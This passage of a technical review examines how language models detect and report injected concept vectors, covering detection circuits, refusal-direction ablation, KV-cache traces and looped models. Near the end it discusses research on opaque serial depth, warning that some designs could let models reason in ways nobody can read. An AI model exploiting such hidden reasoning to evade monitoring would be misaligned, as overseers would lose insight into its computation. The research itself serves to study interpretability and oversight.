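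The shift toward "yes" does not seem to explain detection on its own. Removing the effect of the injection on the 200 features that push most strongly toward "Yes" made no meaningful difference to detection. Macar and colleagues also took pairs of detectable concepts and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23 percent of pairs, both injections led to detection, which could not happen if detection depended on a single "yes" direction. A single direction explained part of the variation between concepts, however, so a simple bias may still contribute.

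### Counting the layers

An injection at layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B leaves 24 layers above it. The strongest evidence carriers are most common in the first of these, layer 38, and the main gate is in layer 45, so the path to the gate spans eight layers and leaves sixteen above it. In principle, one layer for the carriers and the next for the gate would be enough, because the gate acts directly on the score of "No".

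The model still uses some of the sixteen layers above the main gate to compute its choice between "Yes" and "No", because the other gates are spread from layer 45 to layer 61, the last layer.

The position of the main gate seems to be fixed. When the researchers injected at layer 29 instead of 37, the MLP in layer 45 again had the largest effect, although it was now sixteen layers above the injection. If the gate always came eight layers after the injection, it would have been in layer 37. This suggests that whether a state reaches layer 45 in time matters more than how many layers are left to process it. An injection at layer 50 would miss the main gate even though it would have eleven layers above it, more than the eight from layer 37 to layer 45.

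Naming the concept depends on different layers from detecting the injection. Macar and colleagues made the model begin its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and tested whether it could name the concept. It did better the later the injection, whereas it detected injections best in the middle layers. This matches the results from Opus 4.1, which named concepts injected in late layers without noticing the injection. A vector injected near the final layer misses much of the detection circuit, but the word-scoring matrix can still turn it into a word.

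### Noticing without knowing what

If many different carriers lower the same gates, the gates can show that something is there without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald found this pattern in the models' answers. In tests with 821 concepts, Qwen detected an injection in up to 54 percent of trials and Llama in up to 32 percent, but they correctly identified the concept in only up to 14 and 13 percent. Neither model reported a thought in the few dozen runs without an injection.

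The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. They tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. "Apple" made up 75 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common one. Lederman and Mahowald therefore call detection content-agnostic. In their view, the model detects that something is unusual, and it names the right concept only because the injection also makes it more likely to mention that concept.

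To separate the two effects, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, so the vector was absent while Qwen wrote its answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often after injections at layer 50 or above. There was no significant difference after injections at layers 20 to 40. Naming the concept after a late injection therefore depends heavily on the vector being present while the model writes, so it is weak evidence that the model is reporting an earlier state.

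Naming also took longer than detection. Qwen often said in its first word whether it had detected something, and wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct names came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. A model that names a concept after 43 words has had at least 43 passes to do it, with the vector present in each. So a limit on the depth of a single pass constrains the initial "yes" or "no" much more than the name.

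The dissociation is less complete in Gemma. It named the right concept in 66 percent of detections for concepts it detected in at least 90 percent of trials, compared with 47 percent for rarely detected concepts. Detection and naming may share some of the early evidence. Restoring the carriers' uninjected values also reduced Gemma's accuracy when it had to name a concept, from 58 to 38 percent, so the carriers hold information about the content even if the gates discard it.

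### Finding one altered token among ten

In the ten-token task of Zou and colleagues, the model only has to give the injection's location or answer "none", so it doesn't have to name a concept. It can't find the right token through a general preference for "yes" or from the text, which is the same wherever the injection is.

The researchers tried injecting at every layer and chose the one with the best accuracy. This was layer 3 in Qwen3-4B and layer 0, the first layer, in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They scaled each injection to the length of the vector already at that token, which removes one weakness of the earlier sentence experiment by Hahami and colleagues, who used the same absolute strengths at every layer. Very early injection still worked best, which could be because the task needs many layers or because the useful components are in the early layers.

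Zou and colleagues found the gate heads, which control whether the model reports anything, by training a selection of exactly 32 attention heads, about 3 or 4 percent of the total. They chose the heads whose outputs at the last token, when copied from an injected run into a clean one, did most to make the model name a position. A second selection did the reverse. They found the router heads, which influence which position the model names, by replacing the output of one head at a time. The percentages in brackets are relative depths, from 0 at the first layer to 100 at the last.

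| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 32 | 48 |
| Injection | 3 (9%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Range searched for gate heads | 17–23 (49–66%) | 13–16 (42–52%) | 21–28 (45–60%) |
| Router heads | 24 (69%) | 17 (55%) | 29 (62%) |
| Layers above the router heads | 11 | 14 | 18 |
| Named the right position | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| Correctly answered "none" | 89% | 63% | 88% |

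The accuracies are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, such as digits or letters, in order or shuffled, and they vary a lot between labellings. Llama correctly answered "none" in 97 percent of clean trials with ordered letters but only 13 percent with shuffled digits. The averages also cover only the 300 concepts with the highest accuracy, which the researchers selected by screening the models' English vocabulary.

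At the last token, the router heads attended more to the token right after the altered one, but not to the altered token itself. Some lower layer must therefore have moved a trace of the injection to that next token before the router heads could fetch it. A correct answer takes at least three steps: moving the trace to the next token, moving it to the last token and choosing a label.

Zou and colleagues replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one token, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at a different token. The models named the token from the router heads' run in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the token from the gate heads' run in 3 to 5 percent. The gate heads mainly affect whether the model names any position. In a run with an injection, replacing their outputs with those from a run without one raised the share of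 "none" answers from 24 to 81 percent in Gemma, with similar but smaller changes in the other two models.

The layer order in the table is partly a result of the method. Zou and colleagues looked for gate heads only in the layers just below the router heads, starting where trials that would end in "none" began to separate from the others. In Gemma, a wider search that also covered layers 12 to 20 still found most of the heads in layers 21 to 27, but nobody searched above the router heads. The gate heads also don't act only through the router heads. When the researchers fixed the router heads' outputs at their injected values, clean gate heads still made "none" more common. The two groups may therefore supply separate evidence that a higher layer combines. If so, the distance between them does not measure the length of a chain of steps.

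### MLP features or attention heads?

The findings on the two circuits seem to conflict. In Gemma 3 27B, removing the injection's effect from whole attention layers hardly changed detection, and none of the 50 most promising heads helped distinguish detected concepts from undetected ones. In the three smaller models, however, a few dozen heads had a large effect.

This may be because the tasks alter the model's state at different tokens. In the ten-token task, the altered state is at an earlier token, and only attention can move it to the token where the answer begins. In Lindsey's design, which Macar and colleagues follow, the vector is also present at the last token of the prompt, so the MLPs there can use it directly. Zou and colleagues did not study MLPs, and the same model could contain both kinds of circuit.

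Zou and colleagues object that transcoders only approximate the model and that Macar and colleagues relied on another language model to judge the replies. Zou and colleagues' own task needs no judge, but it relies on screened concepts and a single injection layer per model. The word "gate" also has two meanings here. The gate features in Gemma 3 27B produce the default "No", and an injection has to suppress them. The gate heads in the smaller models carry a signal that an injection adds, and the answer returns to "none" without that signal.

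Both accounts put important components between the middle of the stack and about three-quarters of the way up, with at least eleven layers above the main gate or the router heads. The exact location varies between models, with the main gate at 74 percent of relative depth and the router heads at 55 to 69 percent. This range falls within the layers where Claude's J-space holds content that Claude can put into words.

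### Is it only an alarm?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could report an injection much as a smoke alarm detects a fire without representing anything about its own circuits. The model might answer "yes" whenever its processing is unusual, whatever the cause. In Lindsey's design, unusual processing and injected vectors always occur together, so the results can't show which one the model detects.

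Their test adds a third condition, which they call gaslighting. The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and wants to relate everything to it, but the activations are unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections above chance, with very few false positives on ordinary prompts, but they also often classified the gaslighting prompts as injections. When the researchers added manipulated text as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly answered that its activations had been manipulated, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had been. Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues found their circuit, largely passed the original test but also failed this one.

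A lowered gate may therefore provide little evidence of what lowered it. A strange prompt could activate carriers too, though Singh and colleagues did not examine the circuit. They add that even a model that passed the three-way test might not introspect in their strong sense, which requires a second-order representation, or a representation of another of the model's representations. A rule that reports tampering whenever an activation vector is too long would be accurate without such a representation.

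Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a first stage of introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal state and is not a direct translation of it into words. They also have evidence against a detector that responds to any anomaly. When they replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, the models located at most 7 percent of them and named a position no more often than in runs without an injection. The models also rarely named the right position when the concept's word replaced one of the ten tokens in the text and nothing was injected.

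The comparison with random vectors is uneven because the concepts had been screened for high accuracy and the random vectors had not. Opus 4.1 reported a random vector as an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, but only at about four times the strength that worked for concepts. These models are therefore more sensitive to directions that carry meaning than to random ones. This is compatible with the content-agnostic account, since a mechanism can respond only to certain directions and still not distinguish between them.

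The dispute matters for the number of layers because an alarm needs fewer steps than a description of a specific state. The circuit in Gemma 3 27B takes as few as two layers to collect evidence and compare it with a default. A model could need more layers to register a specific state as its own and then describe it, but no experiment has traced such a process.

### Reports that fail with layers to spare

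Detection rates can vary widely between concepts injected at the same layer. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B, which has 24 layers above it, and found detection rates from 0 percent for "silk" to 100 percent for "garlic." The model detected 55 concepts in at least 90 percent of trials and 63 in none. The main gate stayed more active for the concepts the model missed.

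Size doesn't explain these differences. Longer concept vectors did not lead to more detection in Gemma. In the ten-token task, concepts that the models located well changed the gate heads' inputs only 4 to 22 percent more than concepts they located poorly. The larger difference was in how well the heads' attention lined up with those changes. In Qwen, for example, the most important change was 22 percent larger for well-located concepts, but the heads responded to it 80 percent more strongly relative to its size.

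A simple version of the format explanation also fails. Macar and colleagues rotated the vectors of undetected concepts toward the directions that the word-scoring matrix uses for words, and detection did not improve. This experiment tested only the output format. The J-space format could still matter, because its directions differ from those of the word-scoring matrix in the middle layers.

Sometimes the signal for "yes" forms and then disappears. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed it. Injections lowered this ratio for unrelated questions, so a general shift toward "yes" does not explain the signal. Adding more layers of the same kind would not help in such cases,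 because the existing layers already remove the signal before the model can report it.

The clearest evidence comes from changing how readily the model reports. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and this training also teaches many of them to deny having thoughts. Refusal depends largely on one direction in the residual stream, which researchers find by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma 3 27B, the detection rate at a moderate injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and the false positive rate rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. If half of the trials contained an injection, about nine in ten of the altered model's positive reports would be correct.

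The number of layers was the same in both cases, so a shortage of layers did not cause most of these failures. Four other models also improved, though by less, while removing a random direction generally didn't help. Training on about a thousand pairs of answers, where the preferred answer affirmed internal states or something that plays a similar role, also raised detection in most of the five models without adding many false positives. Training them toward an emotional style instead produced many false positives, which suggests that denial itself is part of the obstacle.

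But training after the first stage also seems to create the circuit that detects injected thoughts. Gemma's base model, which has had only the initial training on text, claimed to detect a thought in 42 percent of trials without an injection and about as often with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, the ability to tell the two cases apart appeared only after the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The same training brings a habit of denial that hides part of what the circuit can do. The main gate in Gemma still worked after researchers removed the refusal direction, so the gate and the refusal habit are separate obstacles.

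In a second intervention, which left the refusal direction in place, Macar and colleagues trained a single bias vector and added it to the output of one MLP in every run, with or without an injection. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. It worked best at layer 29, where it raised detection by 75 percentage points, and detection in which the model also named the concept correctly by 55 points, with no false positives.

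Because the trained vector is always the same, it can't carry information about whether an injection has taken place or what the concept is. That information has to come from the injection itself, through the model's existing layers. The vector also made the main gate in layer 45 less important to the answer and features in later layers more important, so at least some of the layers above the gate can contribute to a report that they normally do not produce.

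## Reporting on states from earlier tokens

In most injection experiments so far, the added vector was still present at the token where the model began its answer. But users ordinarily ask about a model's state, such as how sure it was, after reading its reply. By then the state may be hundreds of tokens back, and the model can access it only through attention.

### What attention stores

An attention head in layer l+1 turns the vector h that a token has after layer l into two shorter vectors:

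key: k = W_K h

value: v = W_V h

The key determines how easily later tokens can find this token, and the value is what they receive from it. The software keeps both in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. When a later token reaches layer l+1, the head computes a query q from that token's own vector and gives each earlier token a weight proportional to

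exp(q · k / √d)

where d is the number of entries in the key. It then adds up the values in these proportions.

Attention to earlier tokens helps with self-report because the later token comes after the question. If a state formed at layer 40 of a 64-layer model, 40 layers have already processed the question by the time layer 41 fetches the state. Each later token also gives the heads in layer 41 and above another chance to fetch information about the state, and higher layers can combine what those heads fetch.

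It does not add any layers above the state. In the ten-layer toy model, the 56 routes from layer 4 to a word three tokens later become about 8.5 trillion for a word a thousand tokens later, but each still passes through six layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated how little context length matters in a real model. They counted the longest chain of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, in one forward pass. For Gemma 3 27B, their upper bound is

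11,322 + 20 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. A text of 131,072 tokens therefore lengthens the chain by only 340 operations, or 3 percent, because adding up more numbers takes slightly more steps.

A long text can also make a state harder to find. If q · k / √d is 3 for the token that holds the state and 0 for every other token, that token gets 51 percent of the head's attention among 20 tokens but only 1 percent among 2,000. The model also has to compute a key that suits the question before it has seen the question.

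Models do use such stored information in the ten-token task of Zou and colleagues. The researchers injected a concept at one token but redirected the router heads' attention to the token after a different candidate. On average, the models' most frequent answer was then that candidate, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. In the gate heads, the altered keys and values at earlier tokens contributed more to correct answers than changes in the query or attention weights did.

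### Traces that arrive before the model can use them

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) examines when models learn to use these traces. The researchers used OLMo 3 32B, a 64-layer model whose developers released versions from throughout its training. They gave the model nine short sentences, added a vector to every token of one of them, and asked the model for that sentence's number. They also tried to read the number with a linear probe on the model's layer 24 activations at the last token.

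After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe's accuracy was 98.3 percent, while the model's was still at chance, at 11.1 percent. By the end of training, the probe had reached 99.1 percent and the model 89.6 percent. Even before training, with random weights, the probe scored 37.2 percent. In a further test on random networks, a trace of the altered sentence was still detectable 256 tokens after the list. Attention therefore carries some information forward without training, and the model learns during training to use that information in its answers. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on 288 labelled examples, and there is no evidence that the model uses the same trace as the probe.

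The 89.6 percent score was for injection at layer 0. At layer 6, with a vector of the same relative strength, the finished model scored only 37.7 percent. It still had 57 layers above the injection, compared with 63 for layer 0, so a shortage of layers very probably does not explain the drop. As with Llama 3.1 8B, the components that pick up the disturbance may be near the bottom of the stack. Rubin and colleagues caution that a weak score at one injection layer does not show that a model is generally unable to locate the disturbance.

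### Remembering a state or working it out again

Later tokens can often compute something similar to a stored state without using it, starting from the first layer, because the text that produced it is still in the context. If someone asks whether a riddle was difficult, the model could use a trace of its earlier processing or judge the riddle afresh. The answers will often agree, but only an answer that uses the trace is a report on the earlier state.

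Singh and colleagues require "privileged access", meaning that a report must depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. They examined tests in which a model learns from examples to predict labels derived from its own activations, and concluded that these tests, as currently used, do not meet this requirement.

An injection can separate memory from recomputation because it changes the state but not the text. Lindsey used this in an experiment on prefilling, which means writing part of a chatbot's reply for it. Claude models read a sentence and had to say which word came to mind. Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically said it was an accident.

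Lindsey then repeated the test with the "bread" vector added at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. A vector for an unrelated word did not reduce the disowning as much. Adding the "bread" vector after the prefilled word, at the tokens of the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. If the model had judged the word from the text alone, or from whatever was active when it answered, the timing should not have mattered in this way.

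In the prefill test, injection worked best slightly past halfway up the stack. Injection two-thirds of the way up, which had worked best for detecting injected thoughts, did not work. In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept at the tokens of a sentence and asked the model which word it had been thinking about. Injection two-thirds of the way up again worked best, so the top third of the stack was enough to fetch a concept from earlier tokens and name it. The lower peak in the prefill test therefore more likely reflects where the model compares the word in the reply with its earlier state than a need for more layers to fetch that state. Lindsey suggests that attention heads could make this comparison if their query represents the word and their keys represent what the model was about to say.

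However, the injected vector may have changed what the sentence brought to mind rather than acting as a false memory of an intention. With "bread" active throughout the sentence, the model could have judged afresh that bread was a natural association. The injection had not simply replaced the text, because the model could still copy out the sentence correctly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a related concern, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing, where an intervention produces an accurate report without going through the state itself. They consider the detection of injected thoughts the strongest existing test against it, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected.

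### An injection confined to the first turn

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined detection with a test of memory in an experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model. They stored the keys and values from the first turn, removed the concept vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. That message was a fixed pair of braces and contained no clue, so any effect of the injection had to come through the stored keys and values.

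The added text raised the probability of "yes" from 0.3 to 39.9 percent. It explained how information moves up through layers and across tokens, and it quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

The logit lens results are evidence against a shortage of layers. At the token where the model had to answer, the signal appeared at about layer 48, six layers above the highest injected layer. The probability of "yes" approached 100 percent and dropped only near the output, so the model had enough layers to turn the stored trace into a "yes".

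The cause of this loss is still unknown. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three explanations, none of which they tested:

- Later training may have discouraged claims about unusual abilities.
- Such claims may already be unlikely in the text that the model first learned from.
- The question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on "no".

The effect of removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B supports the first explanation, but that is a different model. The logit lens may also exaggerate the loss, since an early lead for "yes" is not yet the model's decision, and late layers normally adjust confidence. Replacing the output of the last few layers with values from a run in which the model answers "yes" would help settle this. The experiment doesn't show what happens to states that form in the top third of the layers, because none of the injections were there.

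The added text may have worked by making the model less inclined to deny an injection. When asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the model was 68 percent accurate without added text and 84 percent accurate with meaningless Latin filler. Accuracy here is the average of the shares of correct answers with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50 percent. However, the model could answer the salience question from the concept's ordinary effects, without noticing the interference.

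Two larger models reacted very differently to the text on introspection:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with text on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 38% |

The text made Llama report an injection in 97 percent of trials that had none. A higher rate of "yes" is therefore useful evidence only when false reports stay rare, as they did in the 32B model, where the rate was 0.8 percent.

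Some information about the content also reached the later turn. When the researchers gave the 32B model a shuffled list of nine concepts, the scores for the numbers at layer 62 carried 1.05 bits about which one they had injected, out of a possible 3.17. The model almost always identified "programming" and "truth" correctly, but it also often chose them when the researchers had injected another concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that such readouts show only that the injection still has effects, not that the model recognizes it.

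### Writing the state down

A state that forms in the last layers can still be processed by every layer if it first leads the model to write a word, such as "uneasy", which is then fed back in at the first layer. Because this happens with every written word, the number of layers doesn't limit the length of written reasoning. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only the computation between one readable token and the next when they measure how much hidden sequential reasoning a model can do.

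The drawback for self-report is that the model now works from the word "uneasy". If the software had randomly picked "calm" instead, the following sentences would probably have explained why the model was calm. Another model, or a person, could draw the same conclusions from the transcript, so such a report fails Lindsey's internality criterion.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a looser definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They give a minimal example of introspection in which a model correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software draws words. But temperature takes effect only after the last layer, so the model can learn about it only from the prompt or the words already drawn. By Lindsey's criteria, the model is inferring its temperature from text that anyone could read.

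A long written answer can draw on both the original state and the words already written, because the keys and values of the original state remain available while the model writes. An experimenter could separate the two sources by keeping the written words but replacing the earlier keys and values with those from a run without an injection. If the rest of the report stayed the same, it must have depended on the words.

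### Running the same layers again

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, add processing without generating extra text. They send a token's vector through the same layers several times before predicting the next token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, whose 2.6-billion-parameter version runs a stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn, another model from 2025, repeats a core of four layers, with two ordinary layers before it and two after. Other designs loop the middle layers of an existing model or set the number of loops separately for each token.

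If a model runs L layers R times, a state that forms after layer l in loop r has

(R − r) × L + (L − l)

layers left. In Ouro, a state that forms after layer 40 has 152 layers above it in the first loop and only 8 in the last. The reach rule still holds if each repetition counts as a new layer. What changes is that the state meets the lower layers again, including any attention heads that it had already passed. Looping thus builds into the model something like what back-patching does by hand, and could help whether the problem is too few layers or the wrong ones.

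Extra loops do not reliably deliver this benefit. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the gains from adding loops after training as unreliable. *Loop as a Bridge* found that Ouro named injected concepts better only when the injection came in the final loop. It also tested Ouro's judgments of whether answers were safe or mathematically correct. With more loops, Ouro's stated judgments improved, but probes on its activations became slightly less accurate. The gap between the two therefore narrowed partly because the probes got worse.

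Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found a likely reason early injections fail. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, "Italy" was readable in several of Ouro's loops, but the vector for it did not persist from one loop to the next. Zhu and colleagues had trained Ouro to predict the next word at the end of every loop, so each loop converts its results into a form close to words, and the next loop rebuilds the concepts from there. When Wang and Reid swapped one concept for another only in loop 2, the new answer briefly rose in the ranking, but later loops often restored the original. This swap changed the answer in 21 percent of trials, while maintaining it through loops 2 to 4 changed the answer in 38 percent.

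Huginn loses injected content for a different reason. It receives the encoded input again at every repetition and recomputes its state from that input. When Wang and Reid replaced the input partway through, the model switched to the new input's answer in all 30 tests, even when the replacement came after twelve of the sixteen repetitions. Its state retained information for only about two repetitions.

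They also tested report in two ways. In one test, they replaced a concept the model was about to name with another and checked whether the new concept was among its five most likely answers. In the other, they injected a concept the model had not been processing and checked whether that concept became the top answer.

| Model | Layers run per token | Reported the swapped concept | Named the injected concept |
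|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (not looped) | 64 | 69% | Never |
| Ouro-2.6B | 192 | 80% | 31% |
| Huginn | 68 | 98% | Never |

Ouro runs the most layers and is the only model that named injected concepts. The results from *Loop as a Bridge* count against explaining this with the layer-budget argument, because Ouro did best with injections in the final loop, where fewer than 48 layers remain. Wang and Reid attribute its success to the training at the end of every loop, but they can't rule out other causes because they tested only three models, which also differ in size and training data. Their test also measures only whether a model can name the concept, not whether it notices that something is wrong.

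These experiments are a poor test of whether more depth would help, because the extra loops tend to overwrite the state the model is supposed to report. A better test would be to train matched models with different numbers of loops and check that the injected state survives before asking the models to report it.

Some newer designs remove the reach rule's main restriction by passing a vector from the top of the stack at one token to the bottom at the next. A state from the last layer could then go through all the layers again without first becoming a word. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, warn that such models could carry out long chains of reasoning that nobody can read. In the open-weight models they examined, hidden depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said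 that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, differ from GPT-4 in computational depth by less than a factor of two. None of the self-report experiments described here used a model that passes vectors down in this way.

Training can also leave more layers after a state by making the state form earlier. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models on decisions that followed hidden preferences, without training them to describe those preferences. With enough training, the models began to describe the preferences accurately, and the representations of the preferences moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it is represented where the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words can reach it. The finding is evidence that a state's position matters, but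 a state that forms earlier has both more layers after it and different ones, so the finding does not show which of these made the reports accurate.
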